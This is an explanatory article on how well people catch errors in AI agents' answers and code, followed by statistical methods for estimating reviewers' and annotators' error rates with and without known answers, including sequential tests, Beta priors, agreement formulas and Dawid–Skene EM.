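Participants in the first study gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

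In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

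The third study compared the original display with a new one built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Average accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and accepted 22 of 24 correct answers with the original and all 24 with the new one. The gain therefore came entirely from two fewer false alarms. One possible reason the new display didn't help participants catch more errors overall is that the researchers based its annotations on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

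Programmers have similar trouble with faulty code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code failed to subtract refunds. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

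In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its work. But a test or question produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. The number of checks a reviewer runs would therefore be a poor guide to how many defects they catch.

The results for these 36 people are almost exactly what luck alone would produce if they were all equally good at catching defects. By the published counts, six people fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. (The remaining person missed one defect and has no result for the other.) If everyone had the same 39% chance on every defect, the expected numbers would be 5.4, 16.7 and 12.9. Real differences could still exist, since two defects per person are far too few to reveal them. The defects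 also varied a lot in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest.

### Can experience or confidence replace measurement?

It would be much cheaper to read a reviewer's CV than to test them. Experience and training do predict accuracy to some extent, but mostly for groups. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, the 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms had an average specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the seven who didn't. Average sensitivity was nearly the same, at 85% and 84%. The differences within each group were much larger than the difference between them:

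| | Routine readers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, lowest to highest | 51–85% | 34–69% |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 63–97% | 63–97% |

Someone who picked a routine reader over another radiologist would often get the less accurate of the two.

Years of practice may predict accuracy even less well. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, the correlation between months of reading experience and the cancer detection rate was only 0.06, though with so few radiologists even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. *Performance in Screening Mammography Predicted by Radiologist Characteristics* (Applied Radiology, 2021) describes a larger analysis, covering 11 years of a national database. Breast specialists and radiologists who also do diagnostic mammography were more likely to perform acceptably, while those who perform breast ultrasound were less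 likely to.

In the coding study, participants who rated their own Python skill higher fixed more silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation of 0.34 between self-rated skill and performance leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A system could reasonably use self-rated skill to set its prior for a new reviewer, but should let test results override it quickly.

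Reviewers' confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a silent defect in the code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. In the computer-use study, people using the new display who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who correctly rejected one. Giving more weight to confident reviewers would have favoured the people who missed the error.

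People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only relative to their usual rating. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.9 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. But people who gave themselves high ratings in general didn't check more than other people did. Self-ratings might therefore help a system decide which of a reviewer's answers to trust, once it has learned how that person uses the scale, but it can't use them to work out which reviewer is better.

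### How experts compare with crowd workers

Experts differ most clearly from crowd workers at the bottom of the distribution. Some crowd workers answer at random, while even a mammography reader at the 10th percentile for both sensitivity and specificity would do far better than chance. Raykar and Yu find spammers using a score equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This reader would score 0.63, compared with 0.78 for a reader at the median for both and 0 for someone who guesses. A prior can therefore more or less rule out guessing for screening radiologists, but not for anonymous crowd workers.

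Professionals don't always score that high, though. The technology employees who checked Magentic-UI's answers caught 54% of the wrong ones and accepted 96% of the correct ones, for a score of 0.50. A designer who assumed that human reviewers catch 90% of an agent's errors would be far too optimistic for a task like this one.

Comparing accuracy in percentage points also makes experts look more alike than they are. In the voting rule from earlier, moving from 60% to 70% accuracy raises a person's weight by 0.44, while moving from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of mistakes, raises it by 0.70. Two fingerprint examiners with false-match rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would look almost identical on a chart of accuracy, but one would make twice as many false matches. Differences like this matter most in expert work and are the hardest to measure.

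## How many answers does it take to estimate someone's error rate when the right answers are known?

If an annotator answers n gold questions and gets x of them wrong, the natural estimate of her error rate is x/n. To see how far off this is likely to be, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has variance p(1 − p), where p is her true error rate. If her answers are independent, the variances add up, so the number of mistakes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of mistakes by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

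standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For someone who is wrong 10% of the time, the estimated error rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points after 20 questions and 3 points after 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a margin of d either way, the number of questions is therefore

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

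Estimating a true error rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 questions with known answers, and estimating it to within 2 points takes 865. Half of the workers on Snow and colleagues' sentence task gave 20 answers or fewer in total, so many crowd workers answer too few questions for even the 5-point margin.

The formula also requires a guess at p, the error rate the test is meant to measure. For a 5-point margin, an error rate of 20% requires 246 questions, and an error rate of 50%, the worst case, requires 385.

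Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the chance of the estimate being off by d or more is at most 2exp(−2nd²), for any error rate and any number n of independent answers. Setting this bound to 5% gives 738 questions for a margin of 5 points, over five times as many as 139. A factor of 2.8 comes from allowing for an error rate of 50%, and the remaining factor of 1.9 comes from not relying on a bell-curve approximation. Bounds like this are useful for proving that a learning algorithm works, but using them to plan a test for people who are usually right leads to many more questions than necessary.

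### A better interval

The textbook 95% interval is the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this interval often contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. With 100 answers, it contains the true rate 95.2% of the time when that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 10.7%. With 592 answers and a true rate of 0.5%, it contains the true rate only 79.2% of the time. If someone makes no mistakes, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even after only three questions.

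The Wilson interval, from 1927, fixes most of this. It keeps every error rate p that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that x/n lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √((x/n)(1 − x/n) + z²/(4n)).

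Since z² is close to 4, the interval is centred roughly on the error rate she would have had with two extra mistakes and two extra right answers. The table shows both intervals for someone who gets 10% of the questions wrong.

| Gold answers | Mistakes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 20 | 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
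| 100 | 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

The textbook interval includes impossible negative rates in the first two rows, and it understates how high the person's error rate might be. Brown and his co-authors recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar one based on a prior, for 40 answers or fewer.

Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who gets 1 question wrong out of 3 with another who gets 10 wrong out of 30. Both have an observed error rate of 33%, but the Wilson interval is 6% to 79% for the first worker and 19% to 51% for the second. A manager would have good reason to worry about the second worker, but three answers give almost no information about the first.

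A simulation in *Cheaper and Better* (2015) suggests that systems also do better when they account for this uncertainty. Each of 31 simulated workers answered ten gold questions. A selection rule that penalised noisy estimates chose fewer than ten workers, and their weighted vote was more accurate than a larger group's, picked by score alone.

### Deciding costs less than measuring

A system may only need to decide whether to keep an annotator, which often doesn't require knowing their error rate precisely. Suppose a 10% error rate is acceptable and a 20% rate is not, and the designer accepts a 5% risk of dismissing an annotator whose rate is 10% and a 5% risk of keeping one whose rate is 20%.

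A test of fixed length needs a pass mark that is 1.645 standard errors above 10% and also 1.645 standard errors below 20%. The standard errors are 0.3/√n and 0.4/√n, so

1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4)/√n = 0.1,

which gives n = 133. In practice, anyone with 20 or more mistakes would fail. That is slightly fewer questions than it takes to measure a 10% error rate to within 5 points, and about half as many as it takes for a 20% error rate.

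A much larger saving comes from letting the length of the test depend on the answers. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a way to do this, the sequential probability ratio test. After every answer, it updates a ratio: how likely the person's answers would be at a 20% error rate, divided by how likely they would be at 10%. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of online course notes, gives the steps for right-or-wrong answers. With the rates and risks above, they are:

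1. Start the ratio at 1.
2. After a mistake, multiply it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. After a right answer, multiply it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889.
3. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or more, stop and conclude that the error rate is 20%.
4. If it falls to 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 or less, stop and conclude that the error rate is 10%.
5. Otherwise, ask another question.

Here is how the test might go for an annotator who passes:

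| Answers so far | What just happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ten right answers | 0.31 |
| 11 | A mistake | 0.62 |
| 26 | Fifteen more right answers | 0.11 |
| 27 | A second mistake | 0.21 |
| 39 | Twelve more right answers | 0.051 (pass) |

Someone passes after 25 questions if they make no mistakes, and needs about six more right answers for each mistake they make. They fail if they make a fifth mistake by question 9 or a tenth by question 43.

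You can safely check this ratio after every answer. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance that the ratio ever goes above 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. Ordinary 95% intervals don't have this property. A manager who recalculated the interval after each answer, and dismissed people as soon as it excluded 10%, would dismiss far more than 5% of good annotators.

The average length of the test follows from a result called Wald's lemma, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* explains. The average total after the last step equals the average change per step times the average number of steps. It is easiest to use logarithms, so that each mistake adds 0.693 and each right answer subtracts 0.118. For someone with a 10% error rate, the average change per answer is

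0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.0367.

The test ends near −2.94 with probability 95% and near +2.94 with probability 5%, so the average final total is −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0367 gives an average of 72 questions. For someone with a 20% error rate, the average change is +0.0444 and the test takes about 60 questions. (The last answer usually takes the total slightly past the threshold, so the real averages are a few questions higher.)

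The sequential test uses 46% fewer questions than the fixed test of 133 in one case and 55% fewer in the other. These savings are close to the 51% that *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives for 5% risks in an idealised model where evidence arrives continuously. In that model, the saving is always between 36% and 75% when the two risks are equal, and it grows as the risks get smaller. When the risks are very small and very unequal, the saving can almost disappear for one of the two error rates.

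Tests take longest for people whose true error rate lies between the two targets. Someone with an error rate of 14.5% gives answers that favour neither conclusion, so the test takes about 106 questions on average. Some of these tests will run well past 133 questions. A designer can set a maximum length or use the 2-SPRT, a 1976 variant that shortens the test for these in-between rates, according to the US Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*.

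A 5% risk of dismissing a good annotator can be too high if bad annotators are rare. If 20 of 1,000 annotators have an error rate of 20% and the rest have one of 10%, the test will dismiss 19 of the 20 bad annotators but also 49 of the 980 good ones, so most of the people it dismisses will be good. Raising the failure threshold from 19 to 190 cuts the number of good annotators dismissed to about 5. It lengthens the average test only from 72 questions to 80 for good annotators, but from 60 to 109 for bad ones.

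### When mistakes are rare

A short record without mistakes is weak evidence of accuracy. An annotator with a 9.5% error rate has a 5% chance of answering 30 gold questions correctly in a row, so 30 correct answers rule out only error rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. After n answers without a mistake, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 correct answers.

Requiring 300 correct answers in a row from everyone would be a bad idea, though. An annotator with an error rate of 0.5%, half what the standard allows, has only about a 22% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

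A sequential test can tolerate the occasional mistake, but it still needs a lot of questions. A table from the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* gives average lengths for a 5% risk of failing someone at the lower rate and a 10% risk of passing someone at the higher one:

| Rates to tell apart | Average length at the lower rate | Average length at the higher rate | Average length in between |
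|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 81 | 58 | 98 |
| 1% and 2% | 639 | 607 | 925 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 1,289 | 1,222 | 1,863 |

Catching an expert who makes five times as many mistakes as her colleagues therefore takes fairly few questions, but catching one who makes twice as many takes hundreds. Even someone who makes no mistakes must answer at least 222 questions before the test passes them as having an error rate of 1% rather than 2%.

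### Missed problems and confusion matrices

All of these counts are for a single error rate. Only questions that contain a real problem help measure how often a reviewer misses such problems. Measuring a 10% miss rate to within 5 points requires showing the reviewer 139 real problems. If 5% of outputs contain one, the reviewer has to check 2,780 outputs. In breast screening, where about 6 in 1,000 exams involve cancer, the reviewer has to read about 23,000 exams.

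Designers can shorten the test by choosing gold questions that contain problems more often than ordinary work does. If half of them contain problems, 278 questions would be enough to measure both the miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate to within 5 points. But a reviewer who finds a problem in every second question may look harder or flag more readily than she usually does, in which case the test would not measure her error rate in ordinary work.

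Short tests made of typical cases can miss even extreme behaviour. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker who labelled websites and marked almost all of them "G", for general audiences. The estimated confusion matrix showed he was right on 99.9% of the G sites and 0.8% of the "X" sites, which had adult content. If 5% of sites were X, a test of 20 randomly chosen sites would contain no X sites about 36% of the time. He would almost certainly get a perfect score on such a test.

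Estimating a full confusion matrix requires enough questions from every true class. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, note that the number of probabilities to estimate grows with the square of the number of classes. The number of questions grows more slowly, because each answer to a question from one class helps estimate every entry in that class's row. For the hospital audit's four possible verdicts, 139 questions per verdict would total 556. But if the designers drew cases at random and the rarest verdict made up 2% of them, they would need about 7,000 cases to get 139 examples of it.

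Even then, the entries would be imprecise. Suppose a clinician is wrong on 10% of the cases in one row and spreads her mistakes evenly over the three wrong verdicts. Each of those entries is 3.3%, and with 139 answers the margin of error is about 3 points, nearly as large as the entry. The one-coin model avoids this by using one error rate for all cases, so 139 questions of any kind are enough to estimate it.

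### Starting from what is known about other people

Gold questions cost money, because someone has to establish the right answers, and they take up time that annotators could spend on real work. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, considers workers who estimate quantities such as prices and are scored only on gold questions. It suggests using roughly the square root of the total number of answers a worker will give, or about ten gold questions for a worker who gives 100 answers. At a 10% error rate, ten answers leave a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, so the system needs another source of information.

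The other source is the group. If most annotators have error rates near 10% and one gets 3 out of 10 wrong, she is probably somewhat worse than average and also somewhat unlucky. About 7% of people with a 10% error rate would get at least 3 out of 10 wrong. Shrinkage moves the estimate of her error rate from 30% towards the group average, moving it further when she has answered fewer questions.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to calculate this. It is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b, and it serves as the prior. The parameters behave like imaginary answers, a of them wrong and b of them right. After x mistakes in n real answers, the system adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. The updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its average is the new estimate:

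estimated error rate = (a + x)/(a + b + n).

To choose a and b, take the group's average error rate m and the variance v of people's true error rates, and set

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1, a = m(a + b).

In the earlier worked example, the average was 10% and the true standard deviation was about 4.4 points, for a variance of 0.0019. This gives a + b = 46.4 and a prior of about Beta(4.6, 41.7). An annotator with 3 mistakes in 10 answers then has an estimated error rate of

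(4.6 + 3)/(46.4 + 10) = 13.5%.

The prior has the same weight as 46 real answers, so ten answers move the estimate only 18% of the way from the group average to her observed error rate. The table shows how the estimate changes if she keeps getting 30% of her answers wrong.

| Gold answers | Mistakes | Weight on her own answers | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 15 | 52% | 20.4% |
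| 100 | 30 | 68% | 23.7% |
| 500 | 150 | 92% | 28.3% |

The prior also narrows the range of plausible error rates. After 3 mistakes in 10 answers, the updated distribution puts 95% of its probability between about 6% and 24%. With a prior worth only one imaginary answer, half right and half wrong, the range is 9% to 61%, according to Brown and his co-authors.

A designer who used the observed standard deviation of 8 points, which includes luck, would get a prior worth only 13 answers and an estimate of 18.7% instead of 13.5%. The system's error estimates would then rise too much after anyone's early mistakes.

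Shrinkage also prevents infinite voting weights. With it, someone who answers the first five questions correctly has an estimated error rate of 9.0% and a voting weight of 2.31, slightly above the average annotator's 2.20.

The Beta estimate also helps after a sequential test, where the observed error rate is misleading because the test stops when the results look extreme. An annotator who passes after 25 right answers has an observed error rate of 0% but a Beta estimate of 6.5%. The calculation is the same whether or not the number of questions was fixed in advance.

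### When the prior is wrong

A prior does the most harm when someone is very different from the people it describes and the system has to act after only a few answers. The prior above gives almost no probability to an error rate of 50%. If a new annotator guesses on every yes-or-no question and gets 5 out of 10 wrong, the estimate is only 17%. It doesn't reach 40% until he has answered about 139 gold questions. Until then, the system would be giving substantial weight to random answers.

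The designer can fix this with a prior that allows for guessers. Suppose the designer believes that 5% of annotators guess and that the error rates of the other 95% follow Beta(4.6, 41.7). After 5 mistakes in 10 answers, the probability that this annotator is guessing rises from 5% to 76%, and his estimated error rate is 42%. The estimate for the annotator with 3 mistakes in 10 rises only from 13.5% to 16.7%, because she has just a 9% chance of being a guesser.

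With the original prior, the system overestimates the error rates of very good annotators. After 30 answers without a mistake, the estimate is still 6.1%. If the annotator's true rate is 1%, the system will underuse her, though this is usually less harmful than trusting a guesser.

A prior from the wrong task skews everyone's estimate. Average accuracy can fall sharply between an easy labelling task and a hard one, as it did for Liao and colleagues' workers. If the prior says 10% but people on the new task are wrong 30% of the time, each person's estimate will still be only about 20% after 46 answers, and will need more than 400 answers to come within 2 points of the true rate.

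The designer can detect a mistake about the whole group long before that. If 50 people each answer ten gold questions, about 150 of the 500 answers will be wrong, compared with about 50 expected under the prior. No individual has answered enough questions for a good estimate, but the group average is already accurate to within a few percentage points, so the designer can refit the prior to the new task and recalculate everyone's estimates.

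## How can error rates be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Two people who are usually right will usually agree with each other, while someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will agree with anybody about half the time. Agreement rates therefore contain information about accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two people make mistakes independently, with error rates p₁ and p₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is

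q₁₂ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂.

In terms of reliability, θ = 1 − 2p, this becomes

2q₁₂ − 1 = θ₁θ₂.

Two people's agreement rate isn't enough to determine each person's error rate. If they agree on 74% of questions, they might be wrong 10% and 20% of the time, they might each be wrong about 15% of the time, or one might be perfect and the other wrong 26% of the time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI classifiers labelling code comments, so it used 400 human-labelled examples to anchor its estimates.

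A third person makes the problem solvable, because there are now three agreement rates for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve person 1 and dividing by the equation for the other pair cancels θ₂ and θ₃, which leaves θ₁². Taking the square root and converting back to an error rate gives the formula of Joglekar and colleagues:

p₁ = ½ − ½√[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1)/(2q₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose persons 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three terms in brackets are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Since 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, the square root is 0.8 and person 1 has an error rate of 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for person 2 and 30% for person 3.

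Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement rates as 10%, 20% and 30%, because three people who reverse all their answers still agree just as often. Joglekar and colleagues rule out the higher rates by assuming that everyone is right more than half the time.

Scoring each person against the majority answer instead of using the formula can give misleading error rates. In this example, the three people would disagree with the majority on 11%, 15% and 23% of questions, which makes person 3 look much better than he is, partly because his own vote helps decide the majority. More questions don't fix this. In simulations by Joglekar and colleagues with three workers, the average gap between the majority-based estimate and the true error rate was 6.4 percentage points after 200 questions and 6.3 after 500. With the agreement formula, the average gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.0.

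### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates from agreement are noisier than estimates from gold questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to estimate each of the three error rates to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, if all three people answer every question. The last column uses the method from a later paper by Joglekar and colleagues to carry the uncertainty in the agreement rates through the formula.

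| | True error rate | With gold questions | From agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10% | 139 | about 950 |
| Person 2 | 20% | 246 | about 700 |
| Person 3 | 30% | 323 | about 530 |

The most accurate person's error rate is the hardest to estimate from agreement, because her colleagues are right only 80% and 70% of the time. Person 3 has the most accurate colleagues, so estimating his error rate takes only about 1.6 times as many questions as it would with gold answers.

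Joglekar and colleagues tested their confidence intervals on the same-athlete, Schools of Thought and student grading tasks. They repeatedly picked three people at random, calculated an interval for each person's error rate, and checked whether it contained the rate measured against the answer key. On the first two tasks, the intervals contained the measured rate at least as often as the confidence level required, though Schools of Thought is weaker evidence because its answer key is the majority answer. On the grading task, the intervals were slightly too narrow only at confidence levels below 70%, and treating easy and hard assignments separately fixed this.

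The later paper made the intervals up to 40% narrower in simulations, but on real data these narrower intervals missed the measured error rate too often at high confidence levels. Joglekar and colleagues trace the problem to workers who were close to guessing. The formula divides by 2q₂₃ − 1, which is near zero when the two colleagues agree only about half the time. For example, if person 1 has an error rate of 10% and both colleagues are right 60% of the time, the colleagues should agree with each other on 52% of questions. If they agree on 54% instead, the formula gives person 1 an error rate of 22%, and if they agree on 51%, it gives an impossible −7%. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority more than 40% of the time made the intervals considerably more accurate.

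With more than three people, the same paper divides a person's colleagues into pairs, calculates one estimate of the person's error rate from each pair, and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a simulation with seven workers, well-chosen weights made the 50% intervals less than half as wide as equal weights did.

### Dawid and Skene's procedure

The agreement formula gives each person a single error rate. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates a full confusion matrix for everyone, and it uses all the answers together instead of in pairs. If the right answers were known, estimating the confusion matrices would only require counting. If the confusion matrices were known, a weighted vote would give the most likely answers. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

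1. Give every item a starting probability for each class. Li, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models*, note that a majority vote can supply this start.
2. Estimate how common each class is, and estimate each person's confusion matrix by counting answers in fractions. If an item is 70% likely to be a "yes" and someone answered "no", add 0.7 to her missed yeses and 0.3 to her correct noes.
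3. Recalculate the probabilities for every item. For each class, multiply how common it is by the probability that each person would give the answer they gave if that class were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The results below are for the three people in the earlier example, with one error rate per person and enough questions to make the effect of chance negligible. Each round is step 3 followed by step 2.

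| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 11.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| After one round | 12.2% | 17.6% | 27.6% |
| After four rounds | 11.6% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| True error rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The majority vote makes person 3 look more reliable than they are, and the first round corrects most of that error. Later rounds slowly bring all three estimates closer to the truth.

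*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three people are also enough when misses and false alarms have different rates, as long as each person's answers carry some information. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns. The frequencies of those patterns must add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each person and the share of items that are really "yes".

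Estimating the two rates separately can make the inferred labels much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators with three labels per item. When the annotators' errors depended on the true class, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by a single reliability score. When errors didn't depend on the class and nobody was worse than chance, the gap was only 3.3 points. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes, so gains with real annotators could be smaller.

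### Where EM goes wrong

Each round of EM raises the probability of the observed answers under the estimated error rates, or leaves it unchanged. But EM can settle on a solution that is better than any similar one without being the best overall, and the solution it reaches depends on where it starts. *Spectral Methods meet EM* therefore replaces the majority-vote start with a calculation similar to the agreement formula. The calculation divides the workers into three groups, uses the correlations between the groups' answers to estimate an average confusion matrix for each group, and then estimates a rough matrix for each worker. Under the paper's assumptions, one round of EM from this start reaches nearly the best possible accuracy.

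Real data don't always meet those assumptions. Bonald and Combes ran this version of EM on the bird photographs, where a majority vote was wrong 24% of the time. EM was wrong on 20% after one round and 28% after ten. More rounds made the answers fit the model better, but the model didn't describe these workers well enough for a better fit to reduce errors.

EM alone also can't determine which class is which. Swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere, along with the matching entries in everyone's confusion matrix, leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Starting from majority-vote labels usually resolves this, as do a few gold questions. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five items with known labels per class to match the estimated classes to the real ones.

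Questions with no single right answer pose a different problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. The method assumes that each item has one true class, so it can explain disagreement only as annotator error.

### Borrowing strength from the group

Dawid and Skene's original model estimates each person's confusion matrix from that person's answers alone, even if there are only ten. Hierarchical versions add the shrinkage from the previous section, but they must learn the group average and spread at the same time as the right answers. Paun and colleagues call this partial pooling, as opposed to full pooling, which gives everyone the same confusion matrix, and no pooling, which estimates each person's separately.

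They compared these approaches on three of Snow and colleagues' Mechanical Turk tasks and on Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to things. The table shows results for the sentence task and the game. The correlations are between people's estimated accuracy and their accuracy against the answer key.

| | Sentence task: labels right | Sentence task: correlation | Game: labels right | Game: correlation |
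|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 0.78 | 88% | 0.77 |
| Pooled | 89% | 0.84 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Unpooled (Dawid and Skene) | 92% | 0.89 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Partly pooled (hierarchical) | 93% | 0.90 | 89% | 0.76 |

On the other two Mechanical Turk tasks, a majority vote was right 94% and 99% of the time, and the choice of model made almost no difference to the labels. However, partial pooling helped to predict answers that weren't used to fit the models. Its advantage over the unpooled model was clearest on the smallest dataset, where 34 people had answered 177 questions.

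Partial pooling did badly on the game because the players formed two groups. A handful of good players made most of the annotations, and a large number of weaker players made the rest. The model treated them all as one population, so its group average poorly described the good players. A prior with more than one peak, like the one in the previous section with a separate group of guessers, would probably fix this. Until a designer has checked that the annotators form one population, the unpooled model is the safer choice for people with long records.

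The unpooled model also worked well despite the game's spammers. Seven players had admitted to spamming, and they almost always chose the most common class. Dawid and Skene's method estimated that one typical spammer would give the same answer at least 92% of the time whatever the correct answer was, so his answers had almost no effect on the inferred labels.

### The limits of any method

Bonald and Combes ask when agreement is enough to identify everyone's reliability, and how many questions that takes. They study yes-or-no questions with equally common answers and one error rate per person. They require that at least three people do something other than guess, and that the group's average reliability is positive. Without three such people, many combinations of reliabilities produce the same data. The second condition rules out the mirror-image solution, in which everyone's answers are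 reversed. It is weaker than Joglekar and colleagues' assumption because it allows some individuals to be wrong more often than right.

Their method, triangular estimation, works as follows:

1. For every pair of people, calculate 2q − 1 from the questions that both have answered.
2. For each person, find the two colleagues whose value of 2q − 1 is furthest from zero, and use them in the three-person formula. This gives the size of the person's reliability but not its sign.
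3. Find the person whose answers give the clearest evidence of whether they tend to be right or wrong, and set that person's sign.
4. Give everyone else the same sign if they agree with that person more than half the time, and the opposite sign if they don't.

For each pair of people, the system only has to store how many questions both have answered and how many times they agreed, so it can update its estimates as answers arrive.

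The number of questions this takes depends on the quality of the available colleagues. For each person, take the two colleagues whose reliabilities have the largest product, ignoring signs, and calculate the square root of that product. The lowest value in the group is a. If ε is the largest acceptable error in anyone's reliability, the number of questions grows as

1/(a⁴ε²).

An error of ε = 0.1 in reliability corresponds to 5 percentage points in the error rate. The fourth power comes from the division in the three-person formula. For two colleagues with reliability a, 2q − 1 equals a², and chance shifts the observed value by about 1/√n after n questions. The relative error is therefore about 1/(a²√n), so n must grow as 1/a⁴ to keep it constant.

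The last column below applies this to a person with a 10% error rate and two equally good colleagues, for a margin of 5 percentage points. Reaching the same margin with gold questions would take 139 of them.

| Colleagues' accuracy | a | 1/a⁴ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.4 | about 200 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 39 | about 2,200 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 625 | about 37,000 |

An annotator's error rate can be estimated almost as well without an answer key as with one if their colleagues are accurate, but this is practically impossible if those colleagues are right only 60% of the time.

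Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their lower bound matches what triangular estimation achieves, apart from constant factors, a factor of 1 − a, and a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The hard case has one perfect person, two people with reliability a, and a crowd who guess. A large crowd of weak but honest annotators is much easier, because a group's majority vote can serve as a single colleague. If twenty-five people are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time.

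Error rates are harder to estimate when each person answers only a few of the questions. If each person answers a random 10%, any two people share only 1%, so the system needs 100 times as many questions as it would if everyone answered all of them. On the sentence task, workers answered 6% of the 800 pairs on average. If they had chosen at random, two workers would have shared about three pairs. The table gives the share of wrong labels on four real tasks, after Bonald and Combes removed workers with fewer than ten answers.

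| Task | Majority vote | Triangular estimation | EM, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two birds? | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Web search ratings | 14% | 3% | 6% |
| Which event came first? | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10% | 38% | 16% |

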